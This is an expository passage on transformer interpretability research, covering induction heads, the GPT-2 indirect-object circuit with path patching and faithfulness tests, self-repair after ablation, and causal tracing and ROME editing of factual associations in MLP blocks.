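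Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Removing a head of another kind usually raised the score, apparently because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more tokens that context could help predict.

Their main ablations set a head's output to zero but kept all later attention patterns as they were in the intact model. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it hides the most important role of a previous-token head. With the patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right place after the previous-token head that guides it is ablated.

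*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also tested the division of labour, using a small two-layer model that had to pick the correct label from its context. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. By the end of training, these heads contributed almost entirely through the second layer. Earlier in training, they had also helped the output directly.

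For small models with MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations clear evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that they account for most of it. Because MLP blocks are nonlinear, the effect of removing several heads together does not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one. Ablating a head can also disturb neurons that have nothing to do with its function.

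Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the larger models, partly because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for each small one. They could show that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, but other kinds of composition might have formed then too, and larger models have more heads that could take part in them. They therefore described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

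Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more than literal copying. One attended to the corresponding word in an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the combination determines the number. From the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. Literal copying may therefore be a special case of finding something similar earlier in the text and using what followed it. Alternatively, each head may have several functions, only one of which the random-token test detects.

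### What a single layer cannot do

The one-layer models' failure has a partial explanation in a theorem from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, vectors of dimension m, and p bits of precision for each number. If it solves the task on every sequence of length n, then

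h × m × p ≥ c n

for some constant c > 0. Two layers can do the task with a single head each, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows only with log n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number i between 1 and k and wants to know Alice's i-th bit, but only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know i, her message has to distinguish all 2^k possible lists, so it must contain at least k bits.

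They now build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol chosen by Bob, with a question mark at the end. Bob's symbol is a question mark before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The most recent earlier question mark comes just before Alice's second bit, so the correct output at the end is 0, the bit that Bob wants.

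A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. With one layer, a position's key and value depend only on its token and its place in the sequence, so Alice and Bob can each compute their own part of the average. Alice sends the weighted average over her positions, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob combines these with his own part to get the head's output. For h heads, the message has h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor. If the transformer always gives the right answer, Bob learns his bit, so the message must have at least k bits. The sequence has 2k + 1 tokens, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the sequence's length.

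This division no longer works with two layers. The first layer can write Bob's symbol into the position of the bit that follows it, so the second layer's keys at Alice's positions depend on tokens she doesn't have. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to the models with blended keys, even with one layer. Adding a large MLP block would not exempt a model from the theorem, because Sanford and colleagues allow any function to process each position before and after the attention layer.

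The theorem doesn't rule out that a one-layer model the size of Olsson and colleagues' small models could do the task. Those models had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than the roughly 4,100 bits in Alice's list. A more direct reason for the one-layer model's failure is that its attention score for a position doesn't depend on the token before that position, so a head can't single out the token that followed "D". To get around this, the model would have to pack much of the context into the heads' outputs and then unpack it, and a linear unembedding is poorly suited to the unpacking.

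For long enough sequences, the theorem implies that a small model must split the work across layers, combining information about neighbouring tokens before the last attention layer. It doesn't determine which heads combine this information or how many do, and it doesn't prevent those heads from doing other things. The circuit with a previous-token head meets the requirement, and so would GPT-2's position-based circuit or a version spread over a dozen heads.

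Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, considered a layer whose output must let one linear classifier identify the smallest number in a list and another identify the largest. Two heads can do this with low-dimensional vectors and low precision. A single head needs a dimension or precision that grows at least roughly with the square root of the list's length, if the numbers can come from a large enough range and its value vectors are not extremely long. So even for two simple tasks, adding a second head can require much less dimension or precision than enlarging the first. This result depends on the linear readout, and it doesn't show that training would give each head one of the tasks.

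### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing losses, but the term more often refers to learning a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model should answer "down". The answer doesn't have to appear in the prompt, so literal copying isn't enough.

Researchers have proposed a different mechanism for such tasks. They average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts about antonyms to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model produce antonyms without any examples. To find the heads responsible, they use a form of denoising. They shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task, then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.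 Heads with a large effect are called function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Still, in most models, function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads scored similarly high on the function-vector measure.

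This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept every head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did little more harm than removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. In the smallest model, removing either group did about the same harm.

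The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models larger than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of later context more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore arises because they use the same name for different abilities.

Together these results come close to a double dissociation, but between groups of heads rather than single heads. The groups are more distinct than the heads in the full models, because Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that ranked highly on both measures. They also chose function-vector heads by their causal effect on example-based tasks, but induction heads only by where they attended. This gave the function-vector heads an advantage in the accuracy test, even though the tasks used for selection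 and testing were different.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction may be a step towards learning the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the scores may have declined because these heads took on other functions, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also did substantial harm.

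Follow-up studies support the distinction but suggest the groups are less uniform. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the ablations on a standard model, a model that gained layers during training, and a model that applied the same layers repeatedly. The reversal between the two measures appeared in all three. But removing many induction heads hurt example-based tasks more in the other two models than in the standard one, so how much a model depends on each group varies with its architecture.

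*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate heads in three Pythia models and distinguished "writers", which support the correct answer, from "cancellers", which work against it. A head's sensitivity to the task is therefore not enough to establish what it contributes.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traced the effect of a function vector further through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time on ABA and 11% on ABB. Adding a function vector built from 29 heads raised these figures to 86% and 89%. With the vector still added, ablating nine heads that turn the rule into a specific answer reduced accuracy to 13% and 29%. Ablating seven heads that perform a more abstract form of induction instead lowered accuracy on ABA to 65% but left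 ABB at 89%. The vector could therefore fully replace those seven heads for ABB but only partly for ABA, a very similar rule.

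## The 26 heads that pick the right name in GPT-2 small

The simplest induction circuit needs two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a much larger one in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The circuit completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule gives it: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

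The researchers scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name got the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

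| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and write the same information |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Copy this information to the end and turn the name movers away from "John" |
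| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

### Path patching, from the answer backwards

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later block, so the measured effect includes whatever other heads do with it. Wang and colleagues wanted to separate direct influence from influence through other heads. They developed path patching, which changes a head's output only as one chosen receiver sees it. The receiver can be the final logits or the query, key or value of a later head. Testing the path from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 takes three steps:

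1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the three-name version and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query that head 9.9 would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and let everything after it run normally.

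The fall in the logit difference measures how much the path matters. Freezing the other heads blocks any path through them. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so a path through an MLP block still counts as direct.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects on the logits. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative effects. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

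The researchers next used the name movers' queries as the receiver, to find what makes these heads select "Mary" over "John". Four heads stood out, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"). They put about half of their attention on the second "John", and they could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To test this, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both kinds of information pointed to the wrong person. Reversing the name information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher logit, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. So these heads mainly pass on a pointer to the first "John". Making the start of the sentence longer had no effect, which suggests that the pointer encodes the distance between the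 two occurrences rather than an absolute position.

Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values then led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and path patching into the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads. This last link is the key composition described in the previous section. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs of a query-based version of induction in GPT-2, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on these heads' queries. Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

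### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The average still contains the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the full model. The 26-head circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. A version with only 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, even though it left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three of the less clear-cut earlier heads. A good average score therefore can't show that a circuit is complete. Leaving out the negative heads probably helped the smaller version, because removing them from the 26-head circuit raised its score to 4.07.

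Completeness is a stricter test. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. But removing that circuit from the model would do no harm, while removing it from the researcher's explanation would leave nothing. Completeness therefore requires that, for any set of heads K in the circuit, removing K has the same effect on the circuit as on the full model:

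incompleteness(K) = | F(circuit without K) − F(model without K) |

where F is the average logit difference. The score was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. One such set was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which mixes three classes and has no obvious interpretation. The 13-head version did about equally badly in this search, though it did worse than the full circuit on random sets and whole classes.

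Minimality requires every head to make a difference to the circuit's logit difference in at least one setting. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, while restoring head 7.3 raised it only to 0.43. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, about 1% of the full model's logit difference, and the researchers could choose the setting in which each head mattered most. Backup head 9.0 passed by changing the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

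All these tests left the MLP blocks in place. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little damage, but ablating all of those later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task alone. Wang and colleagues do not explain what the MLP blocks contribute, and they say they do not understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a few heads again acted directly on the logits, but some of them attended to neither name.

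### Removing the name movers costs only 5%

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. Of those with no other role, the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The other four were more varied, and two of them copied both names equally.

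Wang and colleagues guessed that this resilience came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

They used 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation could also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which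 normally lowered the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Experiments found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. On average, it rarely made up for a head's full contribution, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct logit rose after the ablation.

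The final layer normalisation can offset part of the effect of removing a head, without any other head taking over. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 20, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to scale up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, so it falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this mechanism, though they treat the figure as rough.

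Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt. Such cancellation may be common in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

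To explain the backup heads, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and the first one to do it signals that it is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the job. As evidence, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names. They also saw backup heads moving names in ordinary text without any ablation. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on Wang and colleagues' sentences and may not be their general function. The explanation does not fit every head, since the model did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads.

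Because of self-repair, ablating a single head can understate what it does. Ablating the name movers does little damage, for example, although they write most of the answer. Measuring direct effects avoids this error but misses heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which work through other heads. Rushing and Nanda point out that if a head has a large direct effect and its loss is fully repaired, its "true" effect is unclear. They worry less about the search for circuits, because repair is usually partial and the most important heads still stand out.

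The result also counts against the strongest claim of modularity, that each subtask has one part of its own. At least three heads write the name, and others can replace them when those are missing. The evidence better fits the weaker claim of specialisation, if the specialised unit is a class of similar heads. Even a class may serve more than one task, since a larger GPT-2 model reuses much of this circuit for another task, as a later section explains.

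### When the ablation helps the circuit

The 87% score depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several other reasonable ways of removing it. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their test kept whole heads, with all the connections among them. Keeping only the listed connections gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%, so the circuit outperformed the full model. Scores fell when activations were replaced with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when the other heads' outputs were ablated at every token instead of sparing the positions where the circuit uses them.

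The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing percentages. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 2 and 4, averaging first gives 3 for both, a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first and got substantially higher scores. They also found that the percentages varied widely across sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

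Some of these differences reflect choices about what a circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions. These are the same in every input of a given length, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another input of that length changes nothing, but setting them to zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, under zero ablation the name circuit would have to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all, while Wang and colleagues' mean ablation preserves that information outside the circuit.

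An ablation can also supply part of the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested sentences that mention both names twice, for example with "Mary was happy" added before the second mention of John. A method that eliminates repeated names would have no name left to output. The full model still favoured "Mary", though less strongly than before, with a logit difference of 2.12, while the isolated circuit reached 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the model fell to 1.23 and the circuit reached 3.17, or 259% of the model's score.

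The circuit did so well because the test averaged out everything outside it, including the information that "Mary" was repeated too. The circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". In the full model, head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attended mainly to "John".

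Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to see how the full model handles these sentences. The model used the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections from the second "Mary", or 20 when the name occurred three times. The enlarged circuits scored 77% and 78%. So the original score for the new sentences was misleading, but the list of heads still applied.

### Families of circuits and changes of input

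Later researchers have responded to the sensitivity of these scores in different ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit from one ordinary run of the model, without patching. For each head that attends strongly to a token, they split its attention score into contributions from earlier blocks along particular directions. They then calculate which contributions would have to disappear for the attention weight to fall below a threshold. They repeat this for the heads that made those contributions, working back through the model. The method requires choosing a threshold instead of an ablation, and it does not trace what caused an MLP block's output.

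The method produces a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, these circuits formed two families, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed more families, which followed the wording of the templates. In Miller and colleagues' earlier results, the standard circuit had already scored higher when the right name came second. A single average score had combined two groups of sentences that the model seems to handle differently.

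Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's families but receives very different inputs. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this mark makes head 9.9 attend to it. When the right name comes first, this mark doesn't help, and the head uses more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions by summarising the texts in which each signal was strong, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They found a similar pattern in another model, where English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences used many of the same heads but partly different signals.

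However, different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed, continuing a repeated sequence as induction heads do, and changed only how common the tokens were. In each of five Pythia models, they ran an automatic search three times for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, as if the models had a special mechanism for them.

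But connections that the search had found for only one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits that did the same computation. When several connections can do the same work, the search has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the input can affect which ones it keeps.

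The study also gives the most direct answer to the problem of unstable scores. It tests the exact connections in a circuit, repeats the search, and checks whether a circuit found on one kind of input works on another. Keeping whole heads instead of exact connections raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to hide any difference between circuits. The study doesn't provide a neutral ablation, so Miller and colleagues' advice to state exactly which task and ablation a score refers to still applies. The copying result also doesn't show that GPT-2's two families of name circuits are interchangeable, because the sentences used for the two families differ in structure as well as token frequency. Testing whether circuits from one family work on the other family's sentences would give better evidence than comparing their connections.

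### Several functions inside a name mover

Everything so far has treated a head as one unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided heads further with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For an OV circuit,

W_OV = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each piece reads one direction of the residual stream, v_k, and writes one direction, u_k, with strength σ_k. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pieces if we ignore biases. The researchers gave each piece a mask m_k between 0 and 1 and fed it a blend of activations from the original sentence, x, and from an altered one, x′:

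input to piece k = m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′

They then made the masks as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals. A piece whose mask falls to zero receives nothing specific to the original sentence, so it is not needed for the task. They applied the same method to QK circuits and MLP blocks.

Only a small share of the pieces mattered for choosing the right name. The heads Wang and colleagues identified contained the most active pieces, which supports their original list. But Ahmad and colleagues found several overlapping functions along different directions within a single name mover. In a related pronoun task, scaling the output along one direction could shift the model between "he" and "she".

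The evidence for separate functions is how few pieces the task needs and what happens when an experimenter changes one of them. The decomposition alone is not evidence, since it works equally well on a random matrix. It also forces the directions to be at right angles, which the model's own functions need not be, and Ahmad and colleagues could not interpret all of them. The evidence shows that name moving uses a small part of the head, but not what the rest does. Wang and colleagues had found that most of the name movers, including the backup and negative ones, also affect predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are usually no names to move. This could be a second function or the same copying applied to other tokens.

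## Whether MLP blocks store facts

The circuit that picks the right name consists only of attention heads. A common view is that MLP blocks store facts, which would make them specialised as a class. A stronger version is that each fact is stored in a particular block, and experiments from 2022 seemed to support something close to this.

### A lookup inside an MLP block

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons, with f as the nonlinear function (and leaving out bias terms):

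MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

The vector k_i contains neuron i's weights in the first of the block's two matrices. They call it a key, because it determines which inputs activate the neuron. The vector v_i contains the neuron's weights in the second matrix and is its value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.)

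Suppose the stream at "Colosseum" is (3, 1), f is ReLU, and the block has three neurons. The first coordinate of the output supports "Italy" and the second supports "France".

| Neuron | Key | Key · (3, 1) | After ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The block adds (5, 1), which favours Italy. Two neurons contribute to this output, and neither has it as its value.

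Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per block. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 training texts that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to texts about television programmes, and another to texts ending in "press", whether the word meant journalists or pushing a button.

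The evidence about values was weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to see which token it raised most, then compared that token with the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a block's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases, the block's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. If these blocks store facts, they mostly store them in combinations of neurons.

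*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value memory of its training data. This includes the matrices inside attention heads, so being able to write an MLP block this way isn't evidence that it is a memory.

### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by intervening on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it has three steps:

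1. Run the model normally, so that it predicts "Seattle", and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one position and layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that activation's effect.

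Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for a very similar prompt, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the stream at the end of the prompt in late layers helped a great deal, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. There was also a surprising second peak at the last token of the subject ("Needle", if each word is one token), where restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

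These last two figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP block or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible. Tracing therefore narrowed recall to one token and a range of layers, but not to one block.

Meng and colleagues ran a further test that supported the role of MLP blocks. They restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers still worked. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recognise the subject and add its properties to the stream, and that heads in later layers carry the sum to the end of the prompt.

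### How ROME moves a landmark

To test this account, they tried to change a fact by editing one MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the block's second matrix, W, as the memory. Its input is the list of neuron activations, k, and its output, Wk, is what the block writes to the stream. Moving the Space Needle to Paris again takes three steps:

1. Record the neuron activations at the subject's last token after various short random openings, and average them. The average, k*, stands for the Space Needle.
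2. Use gradient descent to find an output, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C records which neuron activations are common, and which occur together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Including C in the calculation minimises the squared change that the edit makes to the block's other outputs.

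The edit can still affect other subjects. In the earlier example, the Colosseum's activations are k* = (3, 1, 0) and the block writes (5, 1). Suppose we want it to write (1, 5) instead, and C is the identity matrix. The output for any other activations k then changes by

(−4, 4) × (k* · k) / 10

If the Pantheon's activations are (2, 0, 0), its output changes from (4, 0) to (1.6, 2.4), so the edit places the Pantheon in France too. The edit doesn't affect a subject whose activations don't overlap with the Colosseum's.

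Meng and colleagues measured this leakage with 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer on essentially all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects for which the old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer in 78.1% of cases before editing and 75.4% afterwards, compared with only 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, editing lowered the figure from 83.0% to 78.9%.

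These figures are for one edit at a time. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a score that requires an edit to change the target facts and leave the others alone. They found that the score of earlier editing methods could fall to about 30% when 10% of a set of facts was changed.

### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts, edits generalised best in roughly the layers where tracing effects were large. Hase and colleagues checked whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J could state correctly. Editing methods usually changed layers between 4 and 9, but for many facts tracing identified other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

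If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

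Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure was probably between the last layer and the rest, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested. This left tracing little to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

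Defenders of the 2022 account can reply that it never tied a fact to one block, since Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit should work in many layers, including layers that don't store the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and accept that tracing correctly drew attention to MLP outputs at the subject's last token. In their view, tracing identifies which activations carry a fact, while editing tests where an intervention can change the answer.

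This reply defends the tracing results but weakens the argument from editing. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited block. The conjecture also covered only the middle layers, but ROME worked well in layers 1 to 25 of GPT-J's 28. Finally, the conjecture assumes that middle layers are largely interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which changing the order of layers had little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite one in which it did great damage.

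### One fact in ten small pieces

A fact can be localised and spread out at the same time. Suppose ten MLP blocks each add 0.5 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris" at the token "Needle". Restoring one block recovers a lead of 0.5, and restoring all ten recovers a lead of 5. Editing any one block to add 10 in favour of "Paris" reverses the answer. The fact is localised to one token and ten layers but spread over the ten blocks in those layers, and a researcher can overwrite it through any one of them.

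*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a pattern like this in a model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks, both mainly due to MLP blocks. But when the researchers ablated one layer at a time, no MLP block had an effect above about 0.03. Only the first attention layer had a large effect, at 0.23. The later peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions.

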